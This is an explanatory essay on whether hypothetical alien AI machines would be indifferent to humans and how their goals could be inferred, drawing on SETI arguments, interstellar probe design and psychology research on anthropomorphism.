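# Whether Alien Machines Would Care About Humans, and How Their Goals Could Be Inferred

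## What the question is, and why the visitors might be machines

Since the 1960s, a small number of astronomers, engineers and historians have argued that the first alien intelligence anyone meets is more likely to be artificial than to be a living creature, as people had long imagined. An *alien machine* is a technological system of extraterrestrial origin that chooses its own actions, whether or not its builders still exist. If one came to the solar system, or is already here, it would presumably have goals. The questions are whether those goals would involve humans at all, and whether anyone could work that out by observing the machine from the outside.

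Nobody has confirmed any alien technology, in space or on Earth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, lists decades of radio and optical searches with negative results and notes that there is no evidence of an alien probe in the solar system. Most public claims concern UAP, or unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current official name for UFOs. Tucker (2024), in *Pentagon report*, described a US military review of decades of sightings that found no evidence of aliens. The Pentagon began releasing its files in batches in May 2026. By August, according to Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, its UAP office had still found no verifiable evidence that any report involved extraterrestrial beings or technology. Hundreds of cases remain unresolved, which means that nobody knows what was seen, not that it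 was alien. In October, CBS News' *New UFO files include details of strange triangular craft* covered one of these cases, a silent black triangle nine to fifteen feet across that federal agents saw hover over a ridge. The UAP office thinks it warrants further investigation. Any claim about the motives of alien machines therefore depends on the unconfirmed assumption that such machines exist.

### Motives like ours and motives about us

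Many discussions of contact assume one particular scenario, and *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) traces that choice to the writer's own hopes and fears. Writers can easily make this choice without noticing, because the phrase "human motives" has two meanings. A *human-like motive* is of a kind humans have, such as curiosity or conquest, whatever its object. A *human-centred motive* is a motive of any kind that has humans as its object, such as protecting, managing, studying or harming them.

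Whether a machine's motives resemble ours is a separate question from whether they concern us. A machine that crosses the galaxy to catalogue dying stars has a curiosity any astronomer would recognise, but no interest in humans. One that comes to record human languages has the same curiosity about us. Another might shield Earth from asteroids because it values planets where animals bury their dead in straight rows. No human has ever wanted that for its own sake, but it leads the machine to protect humans. A machine that spends a million years sorting interstellar dust by grain size, for no reason a person could share, has a motive that is neither like ours nor about us.

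People who miss the distinction tend to wrongly infer either that an intelligence that doesn't think as we do wouldn't care about us, or that any intelligence would be curious about us because it would be curious in general. The guardian of the graveyards is a counterexample to the first inference, and the star cataloguer is a counterexample to the second.

*Indifference*, the attitude that the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested for alien AI in 2026, means giving human welfare and human affairs no weight among one's final goals. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means to another goal. A woman saving for the train fare to visit her sister wants the fare instrumentally and the visit more or less for its own sake. If her sister moves in next door, she stops saving. A rough test of whether a goal is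 final is therefore whether the agent would still pursue it without the further purpose.

Indifference is a matter of what a machine ultimately wants, which is easy to confuse with what it knows or does. A machine that has never noticed Earth is ignorant of us, and might care a great deal if it found out. Deliberate non-interference is a way of acting, often for a reason that has to do with us. On the zoo hypothesis, for instance, aliens know of Earth and choose to leave it undisturbed. A hostile machine wants humans to fare badly and a benevolent one wants them to fare well, while an indifferent machine has no ultimate preference either way. A machine that levelled a city just for its metal would therefore count as indifferent rather than hostile. An indifferent machine might also watch humanity very closely if it saw us as a threat, a resource or a source of information. This is *strategic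 interest*, in which the machine pays attention to humans only as a means to its other goals.

### From radio to machines

The visitors might be machines because a society seems to build thinking machines soon after it becomes detectable. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), has argued this for many years. Astronomers elsewhere can detect a civilisation once it uses radio. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," Shostak told Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. In remarks to the BBC that Marketplace (2010) quoted, he put the gap between radio and thinking machines at a few hundred years, "at least if we're any example". Shostak (2009), in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, concluded that astronomers who point their telescopes at habitable planets may be chasing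 "a very short-lived prey".

The first forty-five years of that interval may not have been a fluke. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephony, so a society with radio already has many of the parts for a computer. No such shared component leads from computers to machine minds, so "a few hundred years" is a guess for that stretch.

A short biological phase only matters if whatever comes next lasts a long time. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) proposed that we may live in a *postbiological universe*, one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. A *postbiological civilisation* is one whose dominant intelligence is no longer biological. Dick's argument depends on three premises.

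His first point is that alien civilisations could be extremely old. He took the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and supposed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about the first billion years. If intelligence then took roughly another five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, it could have first appeared about seven and a half billion years ago. He estimated that in our own galaxy it could have appeared four to five billion years ago.

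The second premise is that a technological civilisation lasts more than a hundred years and probably far longer. Only the hundred years is based on observation, since humans have had radio for about that long.

The third is that culture, in the long run, outpaces biology and produces something beyond biological intelligence. Dick bases this on his *Intelligence Principle*, which holds that cultures evolve mainly through their efforts to preserve what they know, add to it, pass it on and become more intelligent. In his words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Under this principle, any society that can increase its intelligence, by AI or by other means, will do so or refuse at its own peril, because knowledge gives an advantage over those who have less of it.

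Dick derives a timetable from these. A civilisation is biological until about a hundred years after it enters the electronic age. Between a hundred and a thousand years it may be a hybrid of organism and machine, and after that it is almost certainly postbiological. Dick compares a thousand years of biology with a billion years of postbiological existence and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

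The number is unreliable, but the reasoning behind it is barely weakened if most civilisations die young. Suppose that civilisations arise at a steady rate, that ninety-nine in every hundred destroy themselves after 500 years, and that the hundredth hands over to machines after 1,000 years and lasts a billion years in all. The ninety-nine contribute 49,500 years of biological civilisation between them. The survivor adds another 1,000, followed by almost a billion years of machine civilisation. At a random moment, the galaxy would contain, on average, about 20,000 machine civilisations for every biological one.

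The argument would be weaker if some long-lived societies stayed biological. If half of them never hand over to machines, then about half of existing civilisations are biological, however quickly the other half went from radio to AI. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the Intelligence Principle, its least supported premise. Dick acknowledges that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution even for Earth, and that without one he can only extrapolate current trends.

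The British cosmologist Martin Rees reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. His essay *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015) starts from the limits that chemistry and metabolism put on the size and processing power of brains, limits that computers do not share. He thinks inorganic intelligence may overtake humans in only another century or two. There is no reason to expect life on different planets to develop at the same time. A planet well behind ours would show no technology, while one around an older star could have a head start of a billion years or more. It would therefore take a remarkable coincidence to find aliens in the few centuries after they built their first transmitters and before machines succeeded them.

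The case for machines is stronger for visitors than for aliens elsewhere in the galaxy, because visitors must travel so far. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 25 trillion miles away, and our fastest rockets would take 75,000 years to get there, according to a newspaper essay by Shostak quoted in Stranger Dimensions' *Seth Shostak* (2021). A machine needs no food or oxygen on the way. Dick adds that it would tolerate vacuum, radiation and hard acceleration, could replace its own parts, and could pass on everything it knew to the next machine, which he considers effectively immortality. Even living beings in full command of their technology would have good reason to send machines first, as humans have done on Mars. Those machines would have to make most decisions themselves, since a question sent home from Proxima would take more than four years to arrive, and the answer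 would take just as long. Rees does leave room for organic travellers who have beaten death or learned to hibernate, so the distances favour any traveller that can survive a long journey, and machines are the most likely candidate.

We could know that a visitor is a machine and still know very little about what it wants. Sensible engineering arguments disagree even about where it would choose to live, which need not be on the mild planets that suit biology. In *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010), Shostak suggests that astronomers spend some of their time on young, hot stars and the neighbourhood of galactic centres, where matter and energy are plentiful. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, rules out the galactic centre because of its heat and radiation, and expects the machines' main bases to be in the cold outskirts, where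 computers run more efficiently.

### One unfinished case

Every step of the postbiological argument extrapolates from human history, a single example that is still unfinished. Humans have radio and computers, but machines have not replaced them. The argument depends on whether "we're any example," as Shostak puts it in an aside. Miletić, who accepts most of the argument, admits that there is no second history to compare with ours, and that an alien culture might reject the postbiological path on religious or philosophical grounds. Rees, in a later version of his essay for The Conversation, allows that life elsewhere need not have followed anything like Darwinian evolution.

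An older objection, that machines can become only as smart as their designers, is weak because chess programs have beaten their programmers for decades. Smithsonian Magazine attributed this view to some scientists when it discussed Shostak's argument. Dick's argument also requires only that machines eventually catch up with their makers, on a timescale where a thousand years is short.

The possibility that a civilisation would refuse to hand over to machines is more serious. Dick grants that prophets of machine succession may underestimate the "moral and ethical brakes" on it, and remarks that the American fight over abortion is a small matter beside the replacement of a species. He answers that such objections may weaken over time as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but this assumes the principle it is meant to defend. A better answer is that a refusal has to hold across a whole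 planet for millions of years, whereas the handover, if nobody can reverse it, needs to happen only once. That favours machines, but it relies on a guess about how societies behave over very long periods, and a few decades of computers on one planet cannot show how often a refusal lasts.

The machines' makers might also never lose control of them. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other civilisation exists, because its self-copying probes would have spread through the galaxy by now. According to Dick, Tipler imagined those probes as roughly as intelligent as humans and still under the command of a biological species. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in 1966 that a society that builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their rule, unless it keeps them dull and destroys them or clears their memories at regular intervals. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between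 Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020) likewise calls the expectation of permanent human control over machines a "conceit". Rees leaves open whether the organic beings behind a signal would still live on their home planet or would have died out long ago.

If living makers are in charge, whether the machine cares about humans depends mostly on the makers, and all the old guesses about biological aliens become relevant again. The makers could not control the machine over interstellar distances by sending orders, which would arrive years late, so they would have to fix its goals before launch and make sure they stayed fixed. Miletić expects that the first such machines would in any case carry their designers' programmed goals and the marks of their designers' culture. No one knows how much of that would remain after a few million years of self-repair and self-improvement,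 perhaps with nobody left at home to check.

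## The case that alien machines would be indifferent to us

Avi Loeb and the philosopher Susan Schneider both expect advanced aliens to take little interest in humans, though they don't mean quite the same thing by it.

Since June 2026, Loeb has chaired the UAP Science Advisory Council, an outside group that reports to a White House panel. That August, Rozsa (2026), in *White House UFO adviser says space aliens don't care*, asked him whether he would be glad to have Donald Trump in office if aliens landed the next day. In remarks that The Daily Beast reprinted, Loeb said that disputes over territory, nationality and ethnic origin probably wouldn't matter to a visitor from interstellar space, since our planet is "just a tiny rock" with a few millionths of the Sun's mass. He said visitors wouldn't care about the United States or who its president is. IBTimes UK's *UFOs and the Fermi Paradox*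 (2026) presented this as an explanation of why aliens might ignore Earth. That is a much bigger claim, because a visitor with no interest in national borders or presidents could still want to study whales.

On 13 September, Loeb published an essay proposing a new line of research called the Search for Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence, or SETAI. According to Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026), he started from that month's alarm about AI on Earth, including a call from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow its development. Loeb suggested that an AI far more advanced than we are might not share our curiosity, our need for company or our wish to talk to other species. A machine could lack all these human-like motives and still have a human-centred goal, such as keeping our species alive, so the essay gives more reason to expect silence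 from alien machines than indifference. 2 News' *What on Earth* also reports Loeb's view that visitors might be disappointed by how humans treat one another, which suggests they would care about us to some degree.

Schneider's claim is about humans themselves, not only their politics. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay that first appeared in 2016, she writes that a truly advanced civilisation "would likely have no interest in us". She had already told Motherboard's *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots* that if such aliens were interested in us, we probably wouldn't be here, and Shostak agreed. Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They’ll Probably Be Robots* repeats her remark that their goals and incentives "could be vastly different from our own". She still opposes Active SETI, the practice of deliberately sending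 signals to the stars, because even if nearly every advanced civilisation ignored us, one hostile one among millions could be catastrophic. Frank Drake and Carl Sagan sent such a signal from Arecibo in 1974.

Alien machines might be indifferent to us because Earth is small, the journey here is long, the gap in ability between them and us is wide, and they may not recognise us as intelligent.

### A tiny rock

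Loeb's remark about the tiny rock contains an argument with two premises:

1. Earth holds a tiny share of the matter and territory within an interstellar traveller's reach.
2. A traveller takes an interest in places roughly in proportion to the matter and territory they offer.

It follows that an alien machine would take hardly any interest in Earth, and even less in how its inhabitants have divided it up.

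The first premise is true. Even within the solar system, Jupiter has about 318 times Earth's mass, and a machine would need far less fuel to carry rock and metal away from an asteroid than to lift the same load off Earth. Loeb said in UnHerd's *The Harvard professor who thinks aliens exist* (2023) that there are billions of other Earth-Sun systems in the Milky Way alone.

The second premise is much weaker, because a place can be interesting for being rare. A botanist will walk past acres of grass to reach one orchid. Earth has life and a species that builds radios, and nobody knows how many of Loeb's billions of systems have either. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) recount in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans* that the biologist Ernst Mayr saw intelligence as an extremely rare adaptation even in the history of life on Earth. If it is as rare elsewhere,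 Earth may be unusual enough to interest alien machines.

A defender of the argument can reply that rarity attracts only those who already want the rare thing. Every pebble on a beach has a unique shape, and nobody has catalogued them. This reply is fair, but it applies equally to size. If a machine's interest depends on its goals, Earth's smallness matters only to a machine that seeks matter or territory. Loeb called the rest of the galaxy "real estate", which is what a human buyer would look for, but he gives no reason to think that this machine would want it.

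If a machine did reach us, however, Earth's small share of the galaxy would make it less likely that the machine had come here by accident. The exception would be self-copying probes of the kind Frank Tipler imagined. They would spread to every star, so their arrival at ours would not show whether they were interested in it. A single machine that had crossed the galaxy to this one star would be harder to explain without some interest in what is here, though that could be the Sun or Saturn's rings.

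### Half a million years on the way

Loeb told UnHerd that "the play is not about us," since humans appeared only recently in the history of the universe.

Suppose a probe cruises at 60 kilometres per second, about three and a half times as fast as the rockets that would need 75,000 years to reach Proxima. Light travels 5,000 times faster, so the probe would take 500,000 years to travel 100 light-years. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, so a probe arriving today from that distance would have set out about 200,000 years before there were any humans to be interested in. A trip from the far side of the galaxy would take hundreds of millions of years.

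The argument for indifference has three premises: the machine was launched before humans existed, its makers fixed its goals before launch, and nobody can fix a goal about creatures that don't exist yet. The conclusion is that the machine's goals have nothing to do with humans.

An alien probe sent in response to human technology would have to be very fast to have reached us already. Humans have used radio since about 1900. Suppose aliens picked up the earliest signals and immediately sent a probe at a tenth of the speed of light. For each light-year of distance, the signal would take one year to reach them and the probe would take ten to reach us, so they would have to live within about eleven light-years for the probe to be here by now. If the probe travelled at 60 kilometres per second, they would have to live within a fortieth of a light-year, and the only star that close is the Sun.

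These figures count against one of Loeb's own suggestions. In *Our Cosmic Neighborhood*, he wondered whether UAP had appeared in recent government data because humans were about to build sentient AI. At any plausible speed, alien machines could have responded in time only if they were already nearby. Loeb does think an old arrival is more likely than a recent one. Semana's *Científico lanzó inquietante hipótesis sobre objetos extraterrestres cerca de la Tierra* reports a talk in Seoul in which he said he was agnostic about alien artefacts near Earth, but that a probe could have reached our neighbourhood millions of years ago, before humans existed. He compared it to a package in your mailbox from someone who is no longer alive.

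The best objection is that Earth showed signs of life long before people existed. Its air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years. Astronomers on another planet could have detected that oxygen with good enough telescopes, suspected life, and sent a probe to study it. If the probe's instructions were to study whatever lives on Earth, they would cover humans, even though its makers had never heard of us.

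Goals often cover people who didn't exist when the goals were set. A lifeboat station that opened in 1824 will still launch a boat for a sailor born in 2000, because its purpose is to save anyone in trouble at sea. The premise that nobody can set a goal about creatures that don't exist yet is false as it stands, because makers can describe such creatures without being able to name them. The timing argument does rule out any slow probe having been sent because of humans, and it makes a goal about any particular nation close to impossible, but it still allows goals such as "study life" or "protect anything that can suffer".

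A machine might also change its mind once it got here. Whether it could depends on how its makers built it.

### What makers put in before launch

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, work through the design of such machines for probes that humans might send. They treat a probe as an *agent*, a rule that takes the history of everything the probe has done, observed and received as reward, and picks the next action. A goal comes in as a function that scores each stretch of this history between 0 and 1. To compare different designs, they borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *pragmatic general intelligence*:

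$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,g,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $V$ is the expected score of agent $\pi$ on goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over a period $T$. The weights $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how much each environment and each goal counts. With equal weights, a probe with an expected score of 0.2 on each of two goals is as intelligent as one with an expected score of 0.4 on a single goal. The measure does not favour goals that involve anyone's welfare, so a probe could get a high score on goals that have nothing to do with living things. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

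The simplest of Hein and Baxter's designs, the Explorer, carries out a science mission with hard-wired objectives. They expect its makers to have studied the target from a distance first, so the objectives can be specific and detailed. The Explorer learns to recognise things from training data before launch, and its expected reward falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like those it trained on. An Explorer trained on lifeless planets might classify Manhattan as a rock formation and move on. It would be about as indifferent to us as a machine can be, but it has so little autonomy that, by one definition Hein and Baxter use, it isn't an agent.

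Their Philosopher probe comes closer to a machine that could take up a new interest. It draws up its own science programme on arrival, and forms and tests its own hypotheses. Hein and Baxter suggest that engineers could base one on a *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself. One part of the program deals with the outside world, while another searches for proofs that a change to the code would bring more reward, and makes the change when it finds one. The program can change any part of its code, including the utility function that adds up the rewards, so such a probe could in principle set its own goals.

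This does not fully answer the timing argument. The machine can revise its plans on arrival, but it accepts a change only after proving that the change does better by the utility function it already has. If it values only dust samples, it will adopt a goal about humans only if doing so brings in more dust. Any interest it took in humans would be strategic, unless its original goal was broad enough to include them.

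Damage could change a machine's goal with no proof required. Hein and Baxter retell Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", in which an AI named Ilse carries human embryos to Alpha Centauri on a 10,000-year flight. Its components fail one after another until it forgets its mission's purpose. The probe in the timing argument would travel for fifty times as long. Still, random damage seems much more likely to destroy a goal than to turn it into concern for a species the machine has never met.

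Makers could also build in some regard for others before meeting any. Hein and Baxter's Philosopher probe would work within limits such as planetary protection, the rules meant to stop spacecraft from contaminating other worlds. Their Ambassador probe, designed for first contact, would obey a Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule against interference, while also keeping its makers safe. Neither probe exists, and humans may be unusual in thinking of such rules. But humans are the only example we have, and they thought of these rules before building their first interstellar probe, which weakens the case for expecting alien machines to lack them.

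### Ants and goldfish

Loeb said in the August interview that if visitors reach us before we reach them, they are probably far more advanced. Humans have had about a century of modern science since the discovery of quantum mechanics, while the visitors might have had a thousand years, or a billion. People often conclude that we would be to them as ants are to us. The conclusion that they would ignore us also depends on the premise that beings ignore whatever is far below them in ability.

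One objection is that people do study ants. Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson won a Pulitzer Prize in 1991 for a book of more than 700 pages about them. Biologists also map ant colonies' territories and record the fights along their borders. An alien that studied humans might likewise care about our territorial disputes more than Loeb supposes.

Hardly anyone studies ants, however, and most ants will never be studied. Biologists who collect ants tend to kill them in alcohol. It is possible to study a creature without giving its welfare any weight, so the objection shows that a wide gap in ability doesn't rule out interest, but not that alien machines would be concerned for us.

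The ant comparison also assumes that attention is scarce. People have limited attention, but a machine with a planet's worth of computing power could watch every human on Earth using a small fraction of its capacity. Schneider suggests that such a mind would have expert knowledge of every field, and asks what could be new to it. But that expertise wouldn't tell it what lives on a planet it had never seen. It would have to come and look, or send something, though it might soon learn all it wanted to know about us.

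Shostak's comparison, in Motherboard, was with goldfish. That helps the argument even less, because people who keep goldfish feed them.

Schneider writes in Nautilus that most of us recoil from killing a chimp, but not from eating an apple, because we feel an affinity with other conscious creatures. This affinity doesn't depend on ability, since a chimp matters to us despite being far worse than a human at mathematics. A conscious machine could recognise from its own experience that we have experiences too. A machine that isn't conscious might have no such reason to value us.

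She has leaned toward different answers on whether alien machines would be conscious. Her chapter *Alien Minds* (2009) concludes that superintelligent aliens probably would be, but the Nautilus essay gives reasons to doubt it. Humans need conscious attention mostly for new tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly uses it. A machine that had mastered everything might therefore do without consciousness for efficiency. Engineers might also avoid building conscious machines so that nobody could accuse them of keeping slaves. Even a conscious machine might doubt that carbon-based creatures can have experiences, as some philosophers on Earth doubt that silicon-based machines can.

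However, consciousness and concern for others do not always occur together. People are conscious, yet they eat pigs, which most of them believe can suffer. A machine that felt nothing but had a hard-wired rule against killing living things would leave us alone. Schneider identifies one way a machine could come to value us, so a machine without consciousness would not necessarily be indifferent.

### Failing to notice that anyone is here

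A visitor could also ignore human affairs because it didn't recognise us as intelligent. Szocik and Abylkasymova, who make this argument, accept that visitors would be more intelligent than we are, because interstellar travel takes more intelligence than humanity has today. But they question the common assumptions that a greater intelligence must understand ours, as if ours were an early stage of it, and that it must at least recognise us as intelligent. If both assumptions are false, the visitor would see us roughly as we see fish. It wouldn't take our cities, radio signals, equations or art for the work of intelligent beings, and it would probably be morally indifferent to us.

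The zoo hypothesis assumes that aliens have noticed humans and consider them worth isolating, whereas the visitor in this scenario can't tell humans from any other animal on Earth.

Szocik and Abylkasymova argue mainly from evolution that a superior intelligence could overlook ours. They hold that humans evolved intelligence to make up for being born without claws, armour or much else to protect them. A species with other adaptations might solve the same problems in other ways, and so would have no reason to look for our sort of intelligence or be impressed by it. They add that modern science is only a few centuries old and played no part in human evolution, so other beings needn't have developed anything like it.

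The first step of Szocik and Abylkasymova's argument creates a problem for it. They infer the visitors' intelligence from their spacecraft, but humans have spacecraft too, if worse ones, so the visitors could draw the same inference about us. The objection is even stronger if the visitor is a machine, though Szocik and Abylkasymova don't assume that it would be one and doubt that intelligent aliens would necessarily build AI. An alien machine is itself an artefact, made by someone who refined metals or did something equivalent, so it seems the least likely of all possible visitors to mistake a satellite for a rock.

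Defenders of the indifference argument could answer that an observer can recognise a structure as built without thinking much of its builder. Most people can see that honeycomb is very regular without concluding that bees are their intellectual equals, and an alien machine might regard the International Space Station in the same way. This answer supports only a weaker version of the argument, in which the machine notices human artefacts but, as in the ant comparison, doesn't consider the species that made them important.

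### Borders and lives

Szocik and Abylkasymova also argue that non-recognition could either help or threaten human survival. A visitor that saw us only as living things might still want to protect life as such, as humans do when they try not to contaminate other planets, and would then take care not to kill anyone. It would also have no reason to fear us, which removes the usual motive for wiping out a rival before it can attack. But it might think that living things need no protection. Its ship could then kill people on landing, and it might give them no more thought than people give to the insects on a road. It might even destroy all life on Earth to stop anything here from evolving into a threat. Szocik and Abylkasymova say that such a visitor would never harm us on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with that last possibility. On balance, they think we would be better off unrecognised.

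A machine could therefore know nothing about human politics and still protect every human life. Indifference to politics is much easier to defend than indifference to human life. The timing argument is the best support for political indifference, since a slow probe from 100 light-years away would have left before any country or president existed. The other arguments also support it, at least for a machine that hasn't studied humans.

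Even so, a machine that didn't care about politics might need to follow it. The New York Sun's *Trump Science Advisor Says Opening Fire on Extraterrestrials Is Risky* reports that Loeb has warned the military to be careful about shooting down unidentified objects, because attacking an alien craft could bring retaliation. The president commands the military, so a machine that wanted to avoid being shot at would have a reason to care who the president was, though only for its own safety.

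The case for indifference to human survival is weaker. A machine has little reason to want a planet as small as Earth, but the planet's size is no reason to disregard the people on it. The timing argument doesn't help either, because makers who launched a machine a billion years ago could have instructed it to protect life. The gap in ability is more relevant, since people kill ants without a thought, though they hesitate to kill chimps. A failure to recognize human intelligence matters only if the machine values lives according to their intelligence, as humans often do.

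In an opinion piece for The Hill, Loeb told readers not to worry about the unknown, because if it had wanted to harm us, it likely would have done so long ago. That may be some comfort about hostile machines, but an indifferent machine could harm us without wanting to. Loeb told The Debrief that the most common interstellar probes might be junk, devices that collect information, or platforms with 3-D printers that turn the raw materials of distant planets into more probes, or even into life. Of these, only the printers would need to use up part of a planet. Hein and Baxter's Founder would also need to, since it is a probe that would use local resources on a large scale and perhaps remake a whole world for settlers. Whether such a machine would stop for a planet's inhabitants depends on what instructions, if any, its makers gave it about them.

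## The case for presuming no motive at all

Nobody knows what instructions an alien machine's makers would have given it, so it is more cautious to presume neither concern nor indifference for humans until the machine itself provides some evidence. People who take this position can accept that the machine has goals, since an alien machine by definition chooses its own actions. They doubt only that we know enough to guess those goals.

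Those who doubt that we should presume any motive have two main reasons. Psychologists have found that people readily see human motives in things that aren't human, and historians have found the same habit among the scientists who search for aliens.

### Two triangles and a disc

The best-known psychological evidence comes from a film about two and a half minutes long. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate, and filmed them frame by frame, moving them slightly between frames. The only other object was a rectangle with a section that opened like a door.

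Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and then wrote down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman. The one student who kept almost entirely to geometry still called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked them why the triangles fought, so their answers show less about what people see unprompted. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, but they disagreed about its reasons. Half thought the triangles were men fighting over a woman. One student saw an angry mother whose two children had come home late, and another saw a witch trying to catch children.

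A third group of 44 watched the film backwards and answered some of the same leading questions. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, it was a father arguing with his wife about their child.

These results don't show that people see motives in almost anything that moves, because the shapes weren't moving at random. Heider and Simmel's own list of scenes has the triangles "fight" and the large one "chase" the others, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. A student who saw a chase was arguably right about what the film depicted. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested the finding 75 years later with 32 new animations, which were also designed to depict social plots.

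Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports that people tend to see interactions as social even in unlikely contexts, but don't always agree on which ones are. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence these judgements differently from person to person, but consistently within each person.

An alien machine would have goals, so an observer who saw it as an agent would be right, but could still be wrong about what those goals were. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One observer might think it is frightened, while another might think it is politely making room. If an alien machine backed away from a jet, the pilot could explain it in the same two ways, and both could be wrong.

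### When people see minds in machines

*Anthropomorphism* is the habit of attributing human characteristics, such as intentions and emotions, to things that aren't human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why people do it more in some situations than in others. The theory predicts that people will anthropomorphise most when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit (*elicited agent knowledge*), when they strongly want to understand and predict what something will do (*effectance motivation*), and when they feel disconnected from other people and want company (*sociality motivation*).

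A visiting alien machine would probably trigger the first two. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) points out that people often use themselves as the default model for an unfamiliar agent, and an alien machine would be extremely unfamiliar. Governments would also be desperate to predict its next move.

Waytz and colleagues tested the effect of unpredictability by asking 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other and the owner couldn't choose which. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher for having minds, intentions and emotions, but the average was only 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.69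 for the predictable ones. They had been told to take the questions literally, and most evidently didn't believe that the gadgets had much of a mind.

In another of their experiments, things seemed more predictable and easier to understand to participants who anthropomorphised them. If treating an alien machine as a person is enough to make people feel they understand it, that feeling is poor evidence that they do.

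The evidence for the third factor is weaker. A 2008 study by Epley and others found that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues repeated the correlational part with 885 people in the United States and found little or no support for the link (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, 2024). Chambers called the result a non-replication and added that later attempts to produce the effect by making people feel lonely had given mixed results (*Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, 2024). The replication's reviewer was most concerned about how little the participants had anthropomorphised anything. Xiao and colleagues did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought them less controllable, which fits the second factor.

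People see human minds in machines less often than the triangles suggest, but they do it more with machines they can't control or predict. Phillips and de Visser suggest that people may attribute less to humanlike robots as they learn how robots work, but nobody meeting an alien machine for the first time would have that experience.

### Astronomers and their own century

The historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau argues in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024) that researchers who search for alien intelligence project the fears of their own time onto aliens.

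During the Cold War, the fear was nuclear war. Frank Drake presented his equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy in 1961, less than a year before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and its final term was how long such civilisations last. Five years later, Carl Sagan and Iosif Shklovsky asked whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after they become capable of interstellar radio. Some proposals for contacting aliens also involved nuclear weapons. At a US-Soviet conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot suggested that the two countries combine their nuclear arsenals into one explosion far from Earth, so that aliens could detect the X-rays. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a series of thermonuclear explosions to signal prime numbers.

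The search changed as people's worries changed. A SETI symposium in 2022 included talks on looking for industrial pollution in the air of other planets. Researchers projected their hopes as well. Drake wrote in 1992 that he fully expected aliens to leave us "vast libraries of useful information".

Charbonneau applies the same argument to AI. She thinks scientists who are anxious about AI on Earth predict we will find it in space, and her examples include Dick, Shostak and Loeb. If she is right, even the idea that visitors would be machines may be a projection. Loeb's SETAI essay, which came out two and a half years after her article, fits her account well because alarm about AI on Earth prompted it.

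Other researchers projected human history onto aliens. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan discuss a 1975 argument by the astrophysicist Michael Hart. Hart argued that if aliens existed, they would have colonised the galaxy by now, "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" includes only the European colonisers, not the people they colonised. Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison when he warned that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's arrival went for Native Americans.

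The SETI astronomer Jill Tarter disagreed with Hawking, arguing that a civilisation that had survived far longer than ours would have had to become cooperative. According to Wright and Oman-Reagan, this optimistic view also depends on a popular version of human history, in which societies mature morally as they age. They add that people can project even while trying not to. Someone who assumes aliens are peaceful because violence is uniquely human is still basing a claim about aliens on humans.

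Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, argues that searching for deliberate signals also requires assuming that aliens share human aspirations, such as enquiry, conquest or colonisation. Aliens might prefer to hide or have no interest in us, and he suggests that it may be arrogant to think we are interesting. He then draws a human analogy himself, comparing aliens who don't want to know us to Amazonian tribes who keep away from modern civilisation.

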